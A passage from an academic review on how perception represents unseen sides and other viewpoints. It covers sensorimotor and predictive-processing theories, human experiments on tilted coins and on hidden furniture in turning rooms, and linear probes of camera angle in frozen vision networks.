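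The two missiles would behave differently, and something in how they are currently built must explain that. Silverman accepts that in people the explanation might include internal representations, but he denies that it must. He borrows the analogy of a coiled spring, whose stiffness determines how it will behave without describing that behaviour. So even if neuroscientists found a detailed model of the tomato's far side in the brain, Silverman could treat it as part of what makes the skill possible. His view is compatible with every interpretation of what visual states are about, and it hardly applies to a frozen image encoder, which makes no movements and whose output does not affect its next input.

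### From predicted input to the sense of reality

In 2014 Seth, in *A predictive processing theory of sensorimotor contingencies*, put mastery inside the brain. He starts from predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain works out the causes of its sensory signals by predicting them. It does this with a generative model, which specifies what input each possible cause would be likely to produce. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each cause:

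p(cause | input) ∝ p(input | cause) × p(cause)

A cause is probable if it would produce the present input and was fairly likely to begin with. According to the theory, the brain's model has many levels. Each level predicts the activity of the level below, and the errors in these predictions travel back up and change the model. Errors with high precision, meaning low variance, are given more weight.

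The brain can also reduce errors by acting. Suppose you are sitting in a garden and notice a flutter at the edge of your vision. The best guess is a bird. To choose where to look next, the brain has to estimate how much each possible eye movement would reduce its uncertainty, so it needs predictions about the results of movements that it mostly never makes. Seth takes this example from the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues. The model now includes, for many different actions,

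p(next input | cause, action)

Such predictions are counterfactual, because they concern what would happen if the perceiver acted. Seth proposes that mastering sensorimotor contingencies consists of having these predictions, and that they explain perceptual presence, the sense that what we see is real and belongs to the world. He calls the range of these predictions counterfactual richness, and holds that the wider it is, the more present the object seems. The perceiver need not act on any of the predictions, so a tomato can seem real to someone who has no wish to walk round it.

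One of Seth's examples is Magritte's painting of a pipe. The image changes as you move, but you can never bring the back of the pipe into view. The brain therefore settles on a model of an image, which makes fewer predictions than a model of a real pipe would.

His main test case is synaesthesia. Some people experience a colour when they see a printed letter. The colour may be vivid and even seem to lie on the letter, but they do not experience it as part of the world. According to Seth, the model has learned that the colour accompanies the letter, but there is little for it to learn about how the colour would change with action. He notes that the colours some people see when they hear music stay the same when they shut or move their eyes. On his account, the colours seem unreal because these people's models are counterfactually poor.

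Dreams and many hallucinations seem real while they last, so the theory requires them to involve rich models. Seth finds this plausible because dreams largely reuse what people experience when awake. But his main reason for thinking that a particular dream involves a rich model is that it seems real, which is what the richness was supposed to explain.

The predictions fit the expected-appearance reading, since they concern the input the perceiver would receive after an action. But Seth distinguishes perceptual content, which depends on the non-counterfactual parts of the model, from presence, which depends on counterfactual richness. The predictions can therefore make a tomato seem real without being part of what the person seems to see. This lets him avoid Gregory's objection about the demon who never acts. The demon would make some of the brain's predictions false, but if nobody is aware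 of those predictions, this is much less strange than saying that the person saw the room wrongly. But if Seth answers Gregory this way, his theory no longer supports Siegel's claim about the content of experience.

The theory is also compatible with the whole-shape reading, since the brain could represent only the tomato's shape and work out the next view from it when needed. But Seth requires the model to encode the counterfactual predictions explicitly.

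### What counterfactual richness would measure

Seth defines richness as the range of conditional sensorimotor relations that a model encodes, but does not give the detailed mathematics. The simplest measure, a count of these relations, would not rank a real pipe above a flat picture of one. Suppose a model of the pipe distinguishes eight equally likely head positions and predicts a different view from each. It encodes eight relations, and the view carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about the position. A model of the picture would also score 3 bits, because the picture also presents a different outline from each position. The measure would have to count something more specific, such as how much new surface each movement reveals.

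Otworowska, Kwisthout and van Rooij (2014), in *Counter-factual mathematics of counterfactual predictive models*, found a more basic problem. Seth builds on a formalisation by Friston and colleagues, the only candidate at the time, which assumes that the brain encodes every probability distribution as a Gaussian, a bell curve with a single peak. The paper's counterexample is a fruit lying on a table with only its bottom visible, which may be an apple or a pear. If you turned it, you would see either a round shape or a cone, and hardly ever anything in between, so the prediction should have two peaks with a dip between them. A Gaussian cannot have this form, because wherever its peak lies, a shape halfway between round and conical is more probable than at least one of the two real possibilities.

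Unseen sides are very often uncertain in the way this example shows. Mixture models, which add several Gaussians together, can have two peaks. But Seth uses precision throughout his theory, and precision, which is one divided by the variance of a Gaussian, does not carry over simply to such distributions. Otworowska and colleagues call the proposal promising but think it urgently needs a mathematical formulation. Without one, nobody can calculate how rich a brain's or a network's model is and compare that with how real things seem.

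### Rival explanations of presence

Wiese (2015), in *Perceptual presence in the Kuhnian-Popperian Bayesian brain*, argues that objects may seem real because the brain represents them as causally connected with the things around them. An experienced tomato, for example, rests on a plate and could touch your hand. Wiese thinks this causal integration is as good a candidate for explaining presence as the richness of the brain's predictions about movement. In a racing game on a flat screen, the player's actions change the view in many predictable ways, but the cars never leave the screen, and they do not seem real. The brain could represent an object's causal connections without representing any viewpoint but the present one.

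Wiese also points out that Seth conflates two features of experience, seeming real and seeming to be an object. A clear blue sky seems real but does not look like an object, and you can do little to change how it looks besides closing your eyes or turning away. The original theory implies that the sky should seem unreal, because perception makes so few predictions about how movements would change its appearance.

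Seth's reply to Wiese distinguishes two kinds of presence. The first, "world-revealing" presence, goes with seeming to be an object and depends on how much richness the brain expects. A tomato has this presence, but the sky lacks it. The second concerns whether something seems real. Things seem unreal when counterfactual predictions turn out false, because the brain then fails to separate causes in the world from causes in the perceiver. An afterimage, for example, moves with the eyes, which violates the predictions that would hold for a thing in the world. A blue sky does not seem unreal, because eye movements hardly test the predictions about it.

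This is a substantial change, because a small number of predictions no longer explains by itself why something seems unreal. The revised theory better explains Gregory's second doll, which came closer or moved away whenever you moved your eyes. The doll's look would change in many ways as you moved, and a model could in principle learn these changes, but the doll would still seem unreal if the brain could not separate its behaviour from your own. The revision also makes richness harder to measure, since a measure would now have to cover expected richness. In the same reply, Seth suggests that the brain's stable representation of an object may partly consist of counterfactual predictions that are "possibly latent". If they can be latent, such a model is hard to distinguish from one that represents only the object's shape.

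Seth suggests that causal integration may depend on the same separation of causes. If the brain could not tell an afterimage's behaviour from that of the eyes, it could hardly connect the afterimage with a table. Wiese suggests that the brain might predict how the tomato would look if the wind blew it about. Seth replies that such predictions are secondary, because the perceiver has to wait for the wind and cannot use it to test a guess. This is a reason to think that predictions about bodily movement matter more to control. It does not answer Cavedon-Taylor's objection, because it does not show that they matter more to whether a tomato looks solid.

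Di Paolo (2014), in *The worldly constituents of perceptual presence*, objects that Seth puts presence entirely in the head. He begins with one of Seth's examples, an ellipse that looks like a circle when it is part of a drawn cylinder. The cylinder is supposed to add counterfactual richness, but it changes the shape the viewer sees without making the figure seem any more real on the page. So richness can affect content as well as presence, and the distinction between them is less clear than Seth's theory suggests.

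Di Paolo then asks what keeps counterfactual predictions correct. When you walk up a slope, there is a strong tendency for you to move downwards, whether or not you notice it. This tendency is a property of you and the slope together, and it is real even while you are climbing. He proposes that presence, the sense that things are real, might be sensitivity to such possibilities around what the perceiver is actually doing. A model in the brain could contribute to this sensitivity but could not determine presence alone. Dreams are hard to explain on this proposal, because a dreamed slope can seem real although no slope is there to shape the dreamer's movements. If he is right, however, a network that learned only from recorded images would lack something that no internal model could supply. It might still have states that concern other views, because Di Paolo's argument is about what makes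 things seem real.

In *Perceptual presence enacted*, Myin, Zahidi and Degenaar reject internal models, or at least the need for them. They think an organism can be attuned to patterns in its surroundings without representing them, just as the solar system follows Newton's laws without representing them. They also explain synaesthesia without a model. An organism that mistakes a reflection in a pond for a fly discovers its mistake when it tries to catch the fly. Nothing corrects a synaesthetic colour in this way, so the experience persists. But nothing in the world supports it either, and they think people can experience this lack of support as a lack of presence.

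The comparison with planets is of limited help because a planet cannot be wrong about gravity, while Myin and colleagues say that an organism's attunement can be "misaligned" with what is in front of it. Such misalignment is close to the kind of error that many philosophers think a representation must allow for. Myin and colleagues also need to explain how someone sitting still and looking at a coloured letter registers that the world does not support the colour. *Presence, objecthood, and the phenomenology of predictive perception* (2015), Seth's brief reply to his critics, reaffirms that perception depends on predictive models.

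### Stored views linked by movements

A perceiver could have internal representations and still lack a three-dimensional model of the scene. Glennerster and Stazicker, in *Perception and action without 3D coordinate frames*, propose that the brain stores many views linked by the movements that lead from one to the next. They accept that people see individual objects as having depth, but deny that perception generally places everything in sight within one coordinate frame, with a single origin and three axes.

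In their proposal, a long list of numbers, r, describes the brain's current state, including its sensory input and its present task. The rows of a table W hold stored states in the same format. The brain multiplies the table by the list and picks the row with the highest score:

k = argmax_i (W r)_i

Because all the lists have the same magnitude as vectors, the stored state with the highest score is the one whose direction is closest to that of the current state. For example, let r be (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0), and let W contain the rows (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1). The scores are 2, 1 and 1, so the first row is selected. Each row has an output attached to it, usually a movement. The movement brings new input, and the comparison starts again.

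On this account, seeing a cube means that each head movement leads to the view that the stored links predict. Someone who received the same views in a random order while moving would not see a cube. The account explains the perception of distance in a similar way. When you move your head, the angles between nearby objects change a good deal, while the angles between stars do not change.

As evidence, Glennerster and Stazicker cite an experiment in which people compared the distances of objects, two at a time, in a virtual scene that expanded around them. The answers were consistent from one occasion to the next, but no single arrangement of the objects could make them all true. By some comparisons object A was further away than D, and by others it was nearer. This counts against the brain using a single accurate map for every task, though perhaps not against it building several temporary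 maps. They say that some findings would refute their theory, such as signs that the brain keeps a map centred on the head during a task in which the head's direction is irrelevant.

The proposal resembles the aspect graph that Briscoe criticised and has the same problem of size. Glennerster and Stazicker suggest that people store features in groups and search them from coarse to fine, which would reduce the number of links. Their suggestion is about eye movements across a scene, and it is less clear that it would help with a sculpture that has 100,000 distinct views. An unfamiliar sculpture is harder still to explain, because the perceiver would have to rely on stored views of other things.

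Of the four readings, stored links most directly support the expected-appearance reading. Each link is about the input the perceiver would receive after a certain movement, so it would be false for the camera that freezes when it moves. The table does not need to include how the mug looks now from a place nobody occupies.

But the support is limited, because the brain could use links between views to represent something other than the links themselves. Glennerster and Stazicker argue that matching stored views also carries information about the layout of the scene. For instance, it can indicate that three objects are close by, since their closeness explains why the angles between them change so much as the viewer moves. A brain could therefore use remembered views to represent where the visible surfaces are, or an object's whole shape.

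### What proponents conclude about machines

O'Regan and Noë mention in passing that their theory also applies to machines. A creature, "or a machine for that matter", is visually aware of something if it exercises mastery of the relevant contingencies and also uses this mastery in thought and planning. A driver absorbed in conversation may, like an automatic pilot, steer safely behind a red car without noticing its colour. This requirement is about what a system can do, so it does not settle whether a system that meets it has an internal model of other views.

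In 2023 Butlin, Long and colleagues drew on neuroscientific theories to produce a widely used list of fourteen "indicators", which *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) describes as properties that would make an AI system more likely to be conscious. A system has one of these properties, embodiment, if it models "output-input contingencies, including some systematic effects" and uses the model in perception or control, as reproduced in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024). According to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), Butlin and colleagues recommend in later work using indicators to adjust one's confidence that a system is conscious, so meeting any single indicator would not settle the question.

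A network that only labels photographs lacks this property, because its labels don't affect which photograph comes next. Networks that predict the results of a robot's or a camera's movements come closer to having it. But a system could have this property without representing how anything looks from another viewpoint. For example, it could model how opening the camera's aperture brightens the image and use this to control the exposure.

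Seth's recent work casts doubt on the idea that a network with rich counterfactual predictions would experience objects as real, although his theory might suggest it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), which Seth co-authored, describes his 2025 and 2026 papers as challenging computational functionalism, roughly the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness, and as exploring more biological alternatives. Its framework sorts theories by the level they take consciousness to depend on, from behaviour and computation to the organism and its relations with its environment. In its illustrative assessments, the probability that current language models are conscious ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on which level the assessor thinks is critical and how they read the evidence. An internal model of sensorimotor contingencies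 is a computational feature, so someone who shares Seth's doubts could accept that a network has expected-appearance states and still deny that anything seems real to it.

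## Experiments on human observers

Noë's account of seeing starts from perspectival shape, so it holds only if a tilted coin looks elliptical in some sense. Briscoe doubts that it does. Philosophers on both sides have mostly relied on their own experience, but in 2020 Jorge Morales, Axel Bax and Chaz Firestone ran an experiment. In *Empirical Evidence for Perspectival Similarity* (2023), Morales and Firestone explain the idea by analogy with colour. People take longer to find a red square among red triangles than among blue ones, and the usual explanation is that red triangles share part of the square's appearance. If a tilted round coin shares part of an elliptical coin's appearance, it should slow a search for the elliptical coin.

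### The tilted coin

Participants saw two coins and had to find the elliptical one as quickly as they could. The elliptical coin always faced them. The round coin either faced them too or was turned so that its outline matched the ellipse. From far enough away, the outline of a round coin turned through an angle θ is cos θ times as wide as it is high, or half as wide at 60 degrees.

Participants took about 70 milliseconds longer to respond when the round coin was tilted than when it faced them, with responses taking around 500 to 550 milliseconds, according to Henke and Weksler's *(Un)conscious Perspectival Shape and Attention Guidance in Visual Search* (2023). Participants seldom chose the wrong coin. In *Shape, Perspective, and What Is and Is Not Perceived* (2022), Burge and Burge report from the experimenters' data that participants in the first experiment were right on 98.5 per cent of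 trials when the round coin faced them and on 94.6 per cent when it was tilted.

The slowdown appeared in all nine experiments from 2020 and in a tenth the following year. One of them varied the coins' height and width independently of their shape, so participants could not simply pick the narrower object. In another, participants looked at the coins for a full second, ample time to work out their three-dimensional shape, before the numbers they needed for their answer appeared.

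The experimenters also used real wooden objects, which stayed in view for nearly half an hour. Every participant could name the shapes perfectly when not rushed. In one of these experiments, accuracy was 98.4 per cent with the face-on coin and 97.2 per cent with the tilted one, but the tilted coin still slowed the search. The tenth experiment repeated this set-up at a distance where the difference between the two eyes' images is especially useful for judging shape.

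### Sensing and perceiving the ellipse

Burge and Burge think these experiments support no conclusion about perspectival shape. Tilting a coin also changes its shading and brings its edge into view, and they say researchers may credit an effect to one factor only after isolating it. Nobody could isolate the outline here, because the two coins have the same outline in the image, and if they matched in every other feature too, participants could not tell which was the ellipse. Morales and Firestone reply that different shading and a visible edge are extra clues that should make the search easier, so these differences do not explain why it gets harder.

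Burge and Burge's better objection is that participants would be slower and less accurate when the round coin is tilted, whether or not the coins look alike, because they have weaker evidence of shape. When both coins face the viewer, participants can tell them apart by their outlines. When the round coin is tilted, the outlines match, so participants have to rely on things like shading and highlights, which Burge and Burge consider weaker evidence. In support, they show that the experiments with the clearest slowdowns also had the largest losses of sensitivity, with a correlation of 0.91.

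Morales and Firestone accept that this explanation, if correct, would be a problem for theirs. They respond by citing the one-second delay and the wooden coins, since people who have had the same few objects in front of them for many minutes have presumably worked out their shapes. This is persuasive but not decisive, because participants still had to find the ellipse again on each trial and still made slightly more mistakes with the tilted coin. Both explanations, however, imply that the visual system registers the coins' outlines from the current viewpoint, since matching outlines could not otherwise deprive people of useful evidence.

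Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to describe this. On Burge and Burge's view, people perceive properties of things in the world, including some that depend on where the perceiver is, such as a plate's slant and distance. They merely sense the elliptical shape that the plate casts on the retina. This sensing can make them conscious of an ellipse, but the ellipse is part of how vision represents the plate, not part of what it represents. Morales and Firestone say this is enough for their purposes, since they were arguing against philosophers such as Eric Schwitzgebel, who says a tilted coin does not look elliptical in any sense.

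The distinction still affects what the experience represents. If the ellipse is only part of how vision represents the coin, the experience is accurate as long as the coin is round and has the slant it appears to have. If vision also represents the ellipse, the coin's outline must also be elliptical from the viewer's position. It would be hard to find a case where only this last condition fails, because the coin's shape and slant determine its outline.

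Cheng, Lin and Wu, in *Perspectival Shapes Are Viewpoint-Dependent Relational Properties* (2022), think that the two teams largely agree without realising it. Burge and Burge accuse the experimenters of introducing a new entity between the coin and the retina. Cheng and colleagues answer that a perspectival shape is a property of the coin, its profile relative to a viewpoint. A round coin can have an elliptical profile from one place and a circular one from another without there being a separate elliptical object.

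Cheng and colleagues add that Burge and Burge already accept such properties, since they say that people perceive slant. This goes slightly too far, because a system could represent a coin as round and slanted without representing the resulting outline, just as you can know a room's length and width without working out its area.

Henke and Weksler grant that the visual system represents the ellipse, but deny that the experiments show it to be part of conscious experience. They rely on a common model of visual search, in which people first prepare a template of the target. A fast process compares everything in view with the template and picks out candidates, which people then attend to one at a time. If the fast process works with outlines, it will reject a round coin that faces the viewer but pick out a tilted one. The participant then has two coins to check instead of one, which takes longer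 even if the tilted coin looks perfectly round.

Henke and Weksler cite evidence that this fast process can work unconsciously. In experiments, a cue that participants did not consciously see changed the speed of their next search by up to about 70 milliseconds, but only when the cue was relevant to what they were looking for. Henke and Weksler also cite a finding that people find a light red target among red and white items faster than a light green one among green and white items, although they rate the two pairs of colours as equally similar. Search speed is therefore an imperfect guide to how alike things look.

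The one-second delay does not rule out an unconscious effect either, because early visual processing continues as long as the coins are in view. Henke and Weksler suggest showing people tilted coins they do not consciously see. If the unseen coins failed to distract them, that would be some evidence that the original effect depends on conscious appearance.

For the four readings, the viewpoint the ellipse belongs to matters more than whether people consciously see it. The ellipse is the coin's profile from the participant's position, so it fits the current-view reading. The experiments suggest that the visual system tracks this profile as well as the coin's true shape. This supports the starting point of Noë's account, but it does not show that people use expectations about movement to get from the ellipse to the round coin. The results also don't show whether the visual system represents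 how things look from other viewpoints, because a system that registered outlines but had no information about the coin's other side would show the same slowdown.

### Changing the effects of movement

Other experimenters have altered the link between what people do and what they see. Several used continuous flash suppression, in which a rapidly changing pattern shown to one eye keeps a picture shown to the other eye out of awareness. They measured how long people took to become aware of the picture.

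In one such experiment, participants in virtual reality used three interlocking cogs to turn unfamiliar objects. The objects broke through into awareness sooner when they responded live to the participant's hands than when they replayed earlier movements. It made no difference whether the objects turned in the expected direction or in reverse. A sensorimotor theorist could reply that people can also master a reversed link between hand and object movements, because it is as regular as the normal one.

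*Investigating the role of sensorimotor spatial dependencies in shaping conscious access* (2024) tested whether having a learnable rule for controlling an object affects how soon people become aware of it. Participants learned to control virtual objects that moved in the same direction as their hands, in the opposite direction, at right angles or at random. Between these sessions, they had to detect stationary versions of the objects under flash suppression. The experimenters predicted that objects with a learnable rule would break through sooner than the random ones. Participants found the objects harder to control as the rules became more difficult, but the planned analysis showed no differences in breakthrough time. An exploratory analysis also showed no advantage for people who had mastered a rule.

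Even the random objects moved only in response to the participant, and this link may have been strong enough to hide any effect of the rules. If so, breakthrough depends on whether people's actions have an effect, not on whether they know what the effect will be. Theories of sensorimotor mastery are about this knowledge.

Skora, Seth and Scott (2021), in *Sensorimotor predictions shape reported conscious visual experience*, obtained a more favourable result with much simpler actions. They trained people to press a key with the index finger when they saw one abstract symbol and with the little finger when they saw another. Participants then prepared one of these actions while a symbol was under suppression. In the first experiment, with 49 people in the analysis, symbols that matched the prepared action did not break through reliably sooner, and the statistics favoured no effect. Each person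 contributed only eight breakthrough trials and used the same finger throughout each block of four.

In the second experiment, with 55 people, the finger varied within each block, and matching symbols did break through sooner. An analysis combining the two experiments also supported an effect. But Skora and colleagues point out that they trained the association in a "reversed" direction, from a symbol to an action. Their participants did not learn what they would see after acting, which is what a sensorimotor contingency describes.

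These experiments provide little evidence about how people represent other viewpoints. A key press leaves the view of the symbol unchanged, and people who turn an object with their hands see its other sides without moving to a new viewpoint. Breakthrough time is also an indirect test of Seth's theory, which is about how real an object seems once someone sees it. An object could enter awareness early without seeming especially real, and a short breakthrough time does not by itself prove that the suppression was weaker.

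*Depth perception changes following adaptation to cue-dependent invariants* (2025) also uses virtual reality. Its stimulus responds to the subject's movements in ways that put its visual cues in conflict. As the title indicates, people's depth perception changes after they adapt. This supports Noë's causal claim that experience of movement shapes how things look. But the change is in the perceived depth of the stimulus in front of the viewer, which is part of the current view.

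### Predicting how a hidden object will look

The clearest human evidence about changes of viewpoint comes from experiments with furnished rooms. When you walk around a bedroom, the bed doesn't move relative to the walls, so in principle you could use the walls alone to work out how the bed looks from your new position. Aldegheri, Gayet and Peelen (2023), in *Scene context automatically drives predictions of object transformations*, tested whether people do this without being asked.

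Participants saw a computer-generated room with a bed or a couch in the middle. The room then turned in steps, as if the viewer were moving round it, and after the second view a grey rectangle covered the object. The total turn was sometimes small and sometimes 90 degrees. Participants couldn't tell which it would be before the object was covered, so they had to use the room to anticipate how the object would look. At the end, the object appeared twice, for 50 milliseconds each time, and participants had to say whether its orientation was the same both times.

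In three experiments, Aldegheri and colleagues showed people a room with a bed that disappeared and then reappeared after the room had turned. The task did not require knowing the bed's original orientation. On some trials the bed reappeared as it should look after the turn, and on others it was 60 degrees off. Both kinds of trial used the same pictures, since whether the bed fitted the room depended on its original orientation and how far the room had turned. The experiments differed in how often the bed fitted.

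| Trials on which the bed fitted the room | Participants | Correct when it fitted | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50 | 71% | 65% |
| 50% | 50 | 70% | 68% |
| 25% | 52 | 71% | 68% |

Participants judged the flashes more accurately when the bed fitted, even in the experiment where it usually did not fit. The size of this advantage was unrelated to how much they said they had tried to anticipate the bed. They do not seem to have followed a deliberate strategy, and such a strategy would not have helped in the last two experiments. The experimenters excluded 119 people who had not performed reliably above chance, but the results were the same with everyone included.

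Aldegheri, Gayet and Peelen (2026), in *Dynamic context–based updating of object representations in the visual cortex*, then looked for the predictions in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. The room now turned by either 30 or 90 degrees. The researchers chose the furniture's two starting positions so that neither the position nor the amount of turning was enough on its own to predict the bed's outline. In one position, the outline was wide after the small turn and narrow after the large turn. In the other, it was narrow after the small turn and wide after the large turn.

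In the first experiment, with 35 people, the furniture came back into view at the end. The researchers trained a classifier, much like a probe, to tell wide outlines from narrow ones using activity in the visual cortex. In early visual areas, the classifier did better when the object fitted the room, scoring 0.31 against 0.25 on a measure of the information available to it. Later visual areas showed no difference. Participants also judged the object's orientation more accurately when it fitted the room (64 per cent against 60 per cent).

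A second experiment, with 30 people, tested whether the prediction was present in brain activity before the object reappeared. On most trials the furniture stayed behind the rectangle, and participants only had to count how often it reappeared. The researchers trained the classifier on brain responses to pictures of furniture without a room, and tested it on activity from the end of the turn, when participants could see the room but not the furniture. In later visual areas, the classifier identified the expected outline better than chance. In early areas the average score was similar, but scores varied too much between people for the result to be conclusive.

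The decoded signal was weak, at about 0.06 on the same measure, but it is hard to explain as a trace of something the participants had just seen. They last saw the object at the same point in both turns, 10 degrees from the start, and the room's orientation alone did not determine whether the outline should be wide or narrow. Some process in the visual cortex evidently combined the object's place in the room with the room's new orientation.

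However, the classifier recovered how the bed would look without the rectangle from the participants' current viewpoint, after the room had finished turning. The experiments did not test whether participants already represented, at the start of a trial, how the bed looked from 30 or 90 degrees further round. Participants could have represented only the bed's shape and its place in the room, and worked out each new outline once the room had turned. This would be enough on the whole-shape reading, with the object's position added.

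Gayet and Peelen (2022), in *Preparatory attention incorporates contextual expectations*, found something similar for distance. When people prepared to look for an object in a scene, their visual cortex represented the object at the size it would appear at the relevant distance. This too is a prediction of how an object that is not yet visible would look from the person's current position.

The experiments leave open whether the brain uses a three-dimensional model of the room or, as Glennerster and Stazicker propose, a set of stored views. In the 2023 data, the advantage for a fitting bed was 6 percentage points when the bed was lined up with the walls and 3 when it was at an angle to them. The larger effect for aligned beds suggests people may encode the bed's position relative to the room. But beds at an angle still produced an effect, and Aldegheri and colleagues think views alone may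 be enough to explain it. They also warn that the task was harder with a bed at an angle, which could have reduced the advantage in that condition.

### Seeing a back that is not there

In 2016, the psychologist Vebjørn Ekroll and colleagues used a conjuror's prop to test how people see the far side of an object in front of them. The prop is a hollow half-ball, which audiences take for a whole ball when its rounded side faces them. The researchers reported that it still looks like a complete ball to people who put a finger inside the shell, and that the finger feels shorter than it is, as though it had shrunk to make room for the missing half.

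The shell is a real version of the mug sawn in half. People who look at it seem to be under an illusion, which persists even when they know the shell is hollow. The whole-shape reading explains the illusion, since it holds that people experience a closed ball when only a shell is there. On the current-view reading, their experience is accurate, so there should be no illusion.

The effect on the finger is easiest to explain if vision represents the ball as taking up space, which requires representing its shape but not a second viewpoint. The experience may also present how the ball looks from below. The illusion is hard to explain as an expectation about what people would see if they moved, because those who know that the shell is hollow presumably expect to see its hollow side if they turn it over.

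### Whether the predictions belong to perception

The persistence of this illusion is a good reason to count the completed back as part of what people see. The case is weaker for the bed behind the rectangle. Aldegheri and colleagues emphasise that the predictions arise automatically and are represented in the visual cortex. No part of the brain was more active for fitting objects than for misfitting ones, which is evidence that participants were not deliberately imagining the expected object.

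But perception can automatically trigger a process that is not itself part of perception. A reader who sees a familiar name may immediately think of a face, but the face is not part of how the page looks. Activity in the visual cortex does not reliably show that a process is perceptual either, because the visual cortex is also active in mental imagery, working memory and mental rotation. In the first imaging experiment, the classifier's success in early visual areas was more closely linked to activity elsewhere in the brain when the object fitted the room. These other areas included parietal and premotor regions that other researchers have connected with mental rotation. This suggests that the prediction may depend on processes well beyond the early visual areas it affects.

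The predictions were also easier to change than the impression produced by the half-ball. The advantage for a fitting bed fell from 6 percentage points to 2 or 3 when the bed no longer fit the room on most trials, so recent experience had some influence on it. Participants could be fully aware that they were looking at a grey rectangle, so the visual system can evidently represent the outline of a hidden bed without making the bed look visible.

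This evidence best supports the whole-shape reading of human vision. People seem to see objects as having backs, and their visual systems can work out a new view when the viewpoint changes. These new views are more likely derived from what people perceive than part of it from the start. Gregory's other-viewpoints content could still be present, since none of these experiments tested whether people represent the view from another position before the viewer or the picture moves there.

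## Decoding the viewpoint from frozen networks and editing what was decoded

Researchers can examine an artificial network much more closely than a brain. They can record every activation, train a probe on any layer, and edit the activations to see what else changes. Most studies of viewpoint in networks begin with a probe, and how much its success means depends on the baseline the researcher compares it with.

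### What makes a probe informative

A probe's success shows that the features contain information about the property. The raw pixels contain it too, and a flexible enough probe could extract it from them, so researchers limit the probe's capacity. Shkolnikov (2026) mainly used linear probes to measure physical quantities from the frozen features of fourteen models. These probes had about 6,000 parameters and could use only a few weighted sums of the features. After training on 6,400 pictures of hands, the best of them predicted finger joint angles with an average error of 6.1 degrees. Probes also recovered the pose of heads and objects, the direction of a person's gaze and the camera's focal length, though some of these much better than others.

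In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) studied a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into square patches and processes them together in a series of layers, that had been trained only to classify photographs. A linear probe on its eighth layer estimated the distance of each patch of an indoor scene with an average error of 0.875 metres. The error was about 1.07 metres on a copy of the network with random weights, so training reduced it by only about 20 centimetres. The random copy probably does this well because things at the bottom of an indoor photograph tend to be closer than things at the top, and even a network with random weights passes on each patch's position. A probe with 257 times as many parameters did slightly worse than the linear one, which suggests that the depth information has a simple form.

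Researchers can also shuffle the labels, pairing each picture with another picture's camera angle. A probe that still predicts the labels well must be fitting chance patterns in the data.

None of these controls shows that the network uses the information, and probe accuracy can be a poor guide to whether it does. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes until it made no mistakes. They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one picture into the network's processing of another. In the final layers, a probe could decode the total count from a single patch of an object more than 90 per cent of the time, but copying the activations of such patches had no effect on the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes decoded the count poorly, but copying one object's activations from a picture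 of two objects into a picture of one changed the answer from 1 to 2.

A network may also fail to express what its features contain. When Shkolnikov asked one vision-language model for joint angles in words, its best average error was 20 degrees, although a probe on the same model's features was off by only 7.3. This comparison favors the probe, which was trained on thousands of correct answers. No finger's angles had a standard deviation above about 16 degrees, so a model that gave the average angle every time would have beaten 20 degrees. But fine-tuning on 2,000 pictures reduced the error of the written answers to 7.5 degrees, which suggests that the model had mainly lacked training in putting the information into words.

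### Two spheres at fixed pixels

Viewpoints are also difficult to test because a probe could recover the camera's direction from any of several cues in the picture. When the camera moves, objects shift, change in size and cast shadows in new places. Ding removed the most obvious cue, the objects' position in the picture. Each of 48 computer-generated scenes contains a red sphere and a blue sphere of equal size on a checkered floor, lit by a fixed lamp. As the camera moves around the spheres, the software adjusts the camera's aim and zoom to keep their centres at the same two pixels. Perspective, shading, shadows and the look of the floor still change with the direction *a* from which the camera views the pair.

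The eight frozen models include four image generators, two encoders trained on pictures alone and two trained on pictures with text. For each picture, Ding averaged the features inside a small square on each sphere and subtracted the blue sphere's average from the red one's. Subtracting the mean over each camera path then left only what changes with the view. The hypothesis is that this remainder, h, follows one rule in every scene:

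h(a) ≈ W (cos a, sin a)

The two columns of W are directions in activation space that together span a plane. Ding fitted a single W to 33 scenes and tested it on eight others. This test is stricter than an ordinary probe, which only requires that the angle can be decoded from the features. Here the angle must predict the features themselves, and the same mapping must hold regardless of the spheres' size and spacing.

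In PixArt-α, which generates pictures from text, the shared plane explained 71 per cent of the variation in the new scenes at block 6 of the network's 28 processing blocks, and none when the labels were shuffled. It explained only 30 per cent in the network's input and 42 per cent after block 5. Attention between the two spheres, which passes information from one to the other, peaks only in later blocks, so the network seems to form the plane before it has compared the spheres much.

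Ding expects a plane within a single scene, because any feature that varies smoothly as the camera circles the scene has a component that follows cos a and sin a. The surprise is that the same plane works for all the scenes. Ding cautions that even this does not show that the network represents an abstract angle, since a visible cue that changed with direction in the same way in every scene would also produce a shared plane.

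### Cameras outside the fitted range

To test the role of visible cues, Ding trained a small network on simple measurements of each picture, such as the areas of the spheres and the sizes and positions of their shadows. If this baseline predicts the camera's direction as well as a probe does, the probe's success is weak evidence about what the vision model represents.

Ding fitted all the probes and baselines on cameras that followed six circles, then tested them on four ellipses. Parts of each ellipse run close to the circles, and other parts go where no fitted camera had been. In the table, a test camera is near if its distance to the closest fitted camera is at most a quarter of the distance between the spheres, and far if it is at least half. A random guess would be wrong by 90 degrees on average.

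| Model | What it learned to do | Variation explained by shared plane | Error, near cameras | Error, far cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | generate pictures | 71% | 4.5° | 6.5° |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | generate pictures | 87% | 6.5° | 22.3° |
| DiT-XL/2 | generate pictures | 68% | 4.4° | 8.3° |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | generate pictures | 52% | 2.1° | 7.7° |
| DINOv2 | encode pictures | 69% | 2.6° | 6.8° |
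| MAE | fill in missing patches | 53% | 2.1° | 6.2° |
| CLIP | match pictures to text | 54% | 2.6° | 8.0° |
| SigLIP | match pictures to text | 41% | 3.0° | 7.5° |
| Baseline (measurements only) | – | – | 2.4° | 63.4° |

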